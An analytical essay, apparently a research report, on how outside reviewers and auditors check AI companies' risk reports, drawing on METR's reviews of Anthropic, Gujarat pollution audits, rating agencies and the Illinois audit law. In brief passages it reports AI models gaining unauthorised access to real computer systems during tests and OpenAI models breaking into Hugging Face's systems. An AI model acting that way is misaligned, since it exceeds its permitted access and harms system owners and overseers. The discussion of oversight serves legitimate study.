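Volunteers review what interests them, which leaves gaps. The LessWrong post on misalignment left out automated research and biological and chemical weapons because Anthropic had treated those subjects less formally. That was reasonable for an author who wanted to analyse a formal argument, but vague sections may need more scrutiny than precise ones. METR's reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research but also left out biological and chemical weapons, for which SecureBio has more relevant expertise.

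Outside reviewers give Anthropic much more attention than other companies. All five of METR's reviews of risk reports concern Anthropic, as do the volunteer analyses described above. Reviewers may choose Anthropic because its fame brings them a larger audience, or simply because it publishes long, detailed reports that give them more to review. Unfortunately, this means that a company can attract more criticism by publishing more.

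### The dispute over METR's independence

In proposing outside evaluators, Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the title's question with an unqualified no.

Gyges thinks the most serious objection is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' conflict-of-interest rules applied to it.

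The funding connections are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025, as Bowman and colleagues' announcement shows.

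Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. METR has no authority of its own, since Anthropic can end its access at any time. Gyges argues that METR's staff know this and so have a reason not to cause trouble.

METR's record is evidence that pleasing Anthropic is not its main aim. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion. In October it published a harsher judgement even though Anthropic had a veto, and in November it suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. METR also refuses cash, so it does not lose a fee if it offends a company.

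However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk every time. Those ratings may well have been right, but nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Friendship could also influence a review in ways that don't show in the published text. For example, a reviewer might accept a colleague's explanation too readily and never ask for the data. This is why accountants have rules about relationships as well as false statements. METR could reduce the concern by assigning staff with no close ties to the company and publishing how it handles conflicts of interest.

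Whether the staffing objection holds depends on what METR is supposed to do. Two and a half people can examine one question in depth for eleven weeks, but they can't watch everything that thousands of employees do. METR may therefore be far too small to act as a regulator but large enough to write good reviews.

The objection that companies can revoke access is harder to answer. METR's terms protect its right to tell readers about redactions, but they can't oblige a company to give it access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal shows that even a company that welcomes one evaluator can turn another away, though it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic feared the result.

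Preparing for an outside review can make a company check its own work more carefully, even if the reviewer has no formal power. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, the company discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

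### Reputation and the other explanations

METR has done some careful work on details that few people examine. It pressed Anthropic about training pressure, reported how many employees it had interviewed, and assessed the company's redactions one criterion at a time. This is evidence that outside reviewers don't only do work that attracts attention, but it is weaker evidence that reputation made them careful, because several other explanations fit equally well.

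METR's staff are paid to do outside reviews and chose an employer with that purpose. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that the whole industry might lose control of its AI systems. It published its four-company report about six months later. People who share that aim have a reason to get the answer right even if nobody notices, and donors who share it have a reason to fund them.

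Access explains much of the difference between the reviews. METR's reputation was equally at stake in October and November 2026, but the October reviewers had one document, while the November reviewers had internal data and about fifteen interviews. The October reviewers attributed the limits of their review to the terms of their engagement. Concern for METR's reputation may have led them to state those limits prominently, but it could not make up for the missing data.

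There is also some evidence that reviewers benefit from being careful. METR's access grew from one employee interview in 2025 to six staff with desks at Anthropic in 2026, after several critical reviews. If Anthropic granted this access because METR had proved rigorous, then reputation rewarded rigorous review. But Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and METR was an obvious partner because it already knew the company's systems. Separating these explanations would require comparing METR with a less careful reviewer that wanted the same access, and no such comparison exists.

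The public response to the November assessment partly supports the rival hypothesis. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could remember and repeat that figure without knowing about the alternative calculations or the fifteen interviews. But Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline, so at least some journalists noticed how much of the evidence was missing.

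The uninvited reviewers provide the closest test of whether reputation can sustain review without salaries or company consent. They have read public documents carefully, sometimes within a day, but have concentrated on one prominent company and the questions that interested them most. No volunteer in the record has spent two months checking the routine figures of a little-known developer. Few people could do that without an income, and the developer would probably refuse to share the figures.

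Anthropic has also used its own model, Claude, as a reviewer. The misalignment part of its August 2026 report includes a section of about two pages entitled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which Anthropic lists separately from its own overall assessment. Claude needs no salary, has no friends at the company and can't hope for a better job, so the usual rewards can't explain how carefully it reviews. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the report is about the danger from Anthropic's models. A flaw that made a model unsafe might also make it a poor judge of the evidence. Using another developer's model would avoid some of these conflicts. Outsiders could also rerun the review with different models and compare the results, if Anthropic gave them the same documents and instructions.

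## Reviewers who are paid, assigned or required by law

Other fields use payment, assignment or legal duty to get tedious checks done when reputation is not enough. The best evidence on whether these methods produce honest checking comes from pollution control in India, where researchers could repeat the measurements that auditors said they had taken.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

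*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers and the regulator changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half of the plants for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

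In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points (80%) less common at the plants under the new system.

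Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. They reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. This trial showed that better checking changed how the audited plants behaved, whereas most of the trials in scientific publishing measured only the reviews.

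### A reputation for leniency

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all of them together except the accuracy bonus, which came later. They have some evidence that the bonus improved reporting further, but they did not assign it at random.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by 21,000. An auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings, provided nobody found out.

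The changes probably also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, rechecking the readings would have been a weak deterrent, because "a reputation for leniency" would still have helped an auditor get hired, as Duflo and colleagues point out. If the fee had stayed low, even an assigned auditor could not have afforded to take the measurements. If fees had risen without rechecking, plants could have bribed auditors to report low readings.

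Under the old system, reputation thus rewarded auditors for leniency. Plants knew which auditors had been lenient with them and controlled who got the next contract. In the condition q > c/b, high values of q and b can work against thoroughness if the audited party supplies the reward. AI companies that choose their own reviewers have similar power, but they also need the public to believe the result, whereas a Gujarat plant only had to satisfy a regulator that, in practice, hardly examined the reports.

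Rechecking reviews can help where reputation is a weak incentive. In the invented example used earlier, a reviewer saved 35 units of effort by writing a superficial review. If someone rechecks 20% of reviews and recognises 90% of the superficial ones, the chance of being caught is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. The penalty must then be greater than 35/0.18, or about 194 units, to outweigh the effort saved. A ban on further reviewing could be a large enough penalty, though a small loss of respect might not be.

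A risk report is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two experts can study the same evidence and disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. A second reviewer can rerun a test, recalculate a figure or interview an employee again, but cannot measure the risk directly. Rechecking would also take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of it would take more than five, and the second team would need access to the same confidential data.

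### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Concern for its reputation should make an agency careful, because its ratings are worth little if investors do not trust them. But many agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest reputation does not fully overcome this conflict. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake.

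Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of loans or other debts). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that produced them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had staff who could rate more accurately, but concern for its reputation did not bring the ratings up to their standard.

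These studies do not rule out an effect of reputation, since the agencies might have been even less accurate without it. But reputation should discipline rating agencies more effectively than it disciplines AI reviewers, because a borrower's default eventually exposes an overly generous rating, while an overly generous review of a risk report may never be exposed.

### Paying for errors found

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern that began in 2024, pays people to look for errors in influential scientific papers, initially in psychology. Reviewers earn a fee for examining a paper and a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. The authors must agree to take part and are also paid.

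The fee matters as much as the bonus because it pays for checks that find nothing wrong, which earn few citations and little attention. A bonus alone would encourage checkers to pick papers they already suspected and to stop once finding another error seemed unlikely.

Such a scheme could work for some problems in risk reports. In Anthropic's staff survey, for example, a third party could have confirmed METR's finding about the unanswered question. But METR's criticism that the survey had too few participants was a judgement, and Anthropic could have disputed how serious the problem was. It would be even harder to set a price for noticing that a report had overlooked an important danger. Error payments therefore reward finding mistakes that can be confirmed, and somebody else would still have to judge whether the whole argument is sound.

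Somebody independent also has to decide how serious each error is, because a company paying the bonuses would save money by calling errors minor and checkers would earn more by exaggerating them.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter independence rules than outside reviewers currently follow. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies. People who moved between the AI industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which suggests that companies would still choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

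They recommend their lowest level of assurance as a starting point for frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and an audit would expire when its main assumptions no longer held.

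An "auditor of auditors" would do roughly what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It would be a nonprofit like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. Each group might leave the others to pay, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

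*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how reviewers should work once they are inside a company. Evaluators would have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason.

The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not criticism it merely disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. The company would publish its response and name a senior employee to oversee it. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government if nobody else dealt with them.

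These rules would make it harder for a company to ignore a good review, but would do less to ensure that the review is good. The main recommendations include agreeing in advance on terms for evaluators' independence, but do not name an outside body to choose the evaluators, pay them or recheck their work. Quarterly reports would give readers a longer record on which to judge the evaluators.

Experience with such assessments is limited. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is encouraging evidence of what evaluators can find when given access, but METR already had a strong reputation, and a less motivated evaluator might not have found as much.

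### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

The Code, published in July 2025, exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the Code's conditions. A company can also go without them if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

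The Code requires more than an evaluator's presence, because other parts of Appendix 3 call for scientific rigour and adequate resources. But Appendix 3.5 concerns testing models, so an evaluator could test a model thoroughly without judging whether the company's risk report draws the right conclusion from all its evidence.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits under Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

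Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that a company that crosses the threshold after that will have 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risks as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks.

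An audit of this kind could establish whether a company keeps its promises, which volunteers who score safety frameworks usually cannot do. It is less likely to establish whether the promises are good enough, because an auditor may find few faults in a company that promises little and keeps its word.

The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have relevant competence. According to McDermott's account of the bill before it became law, the auditor gets access to unredacted material, can have no financial interest in the company apart from the fee, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, according to Wilson Sonsini.

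But the company still hires and pays the auditor. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. In that respect, Illinois will control its auditors less closely than Gujarat did before the experiment. Publishing the reports may partly compensate, since critics can look for weak audits, but they won't see what the company redacted.

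### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This includes trying to make the models misbehave, assessing whether they pursue unintended aims, and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

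Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It says neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). There are also no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether Accenture's terms protect its independence.

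The two companies also have extensive business ties. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the evaluation deal. This rise suggests that investors expected the relationship to be valuable.

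In October, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without the evaluation fee, but a harsh verdict might damage its business of helping other companies use Claude. The fee is therefore only part of the conflict of interest. METR has no comparable business to lose, though it relies on Anthropic for access.

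| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but hardly at all in practice |
| Gujarat during the experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Apparently the company, under standard terms | Undecided | An "auditor of auditors" |
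| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Presumably the company | Not stated in the main recommendations | No separate body in the main recommendations |
| Illinois from 2028 | The company | The company | No dedicated body |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No body announced |

### Four objections

Critics of compulsory auditing can reasonably doubt that there are enough qualified people. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Paying reviewers more may help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the better-paid system than it needed in both years, and *Biology Open* found reviewers more easily when it paid them. But those auditors and reviewers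 already had the necessary skills, and the supply of people who can judge frontier AI may take years to grow. Illinois has reduced the immediate demand for auditors by covering only large developers and delaying the first audits until 2028.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a legal duty can also turn auditing into box-ticking. In Gujarat's original system, the regulator did not trust the reports and so hardly used them, which gave auditors little reason to make them accurate. In the experiment, the same legal requirement produced far more truthful reports once the incentives changed, which shows that the duty itself was not the problem. Auditors of AI companies would similarly need someone to recheck part of their work and act on their findings.

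The evidence that dependence on fees makes reviewers lenient is stronger. The Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result addresses only part of this problem, because a company can pay the full fee for a critical audit and hire someone else the following year. Fixed fees don't reliably prevent leniency either. In the laboratory investment game, raters on fixed pay were more lenient than unpaid ones, whereas auditors on a flat fee in Gujarat became more truthful. One likely reason is that nobody checked the raters, while the auditors knew that engineering colleges would repeat some of their measurements.

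Finally, compulsion might destroy goodwill. Companies that now volunteer information might share only what the law demands, and reviewers who work out of conviction might start to treat the job as a routine service. There is little direct evidence on whether either happens in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, so at least two large developers did not see compulsory audits as a reason to stop cooperating. But a company risks much less by supporting a bill than by showing an auditor evidence that could embarrass it.

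The Gujarat results are slightly reassuring about how companies respond to stricter audits. Plants under the stricter system submitted audit reports about as often as other plants did, at 70% in both years, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second. But submission was already compulsory, so these figures don't show whether companies would have avoided the stricter audits if they had a choice.
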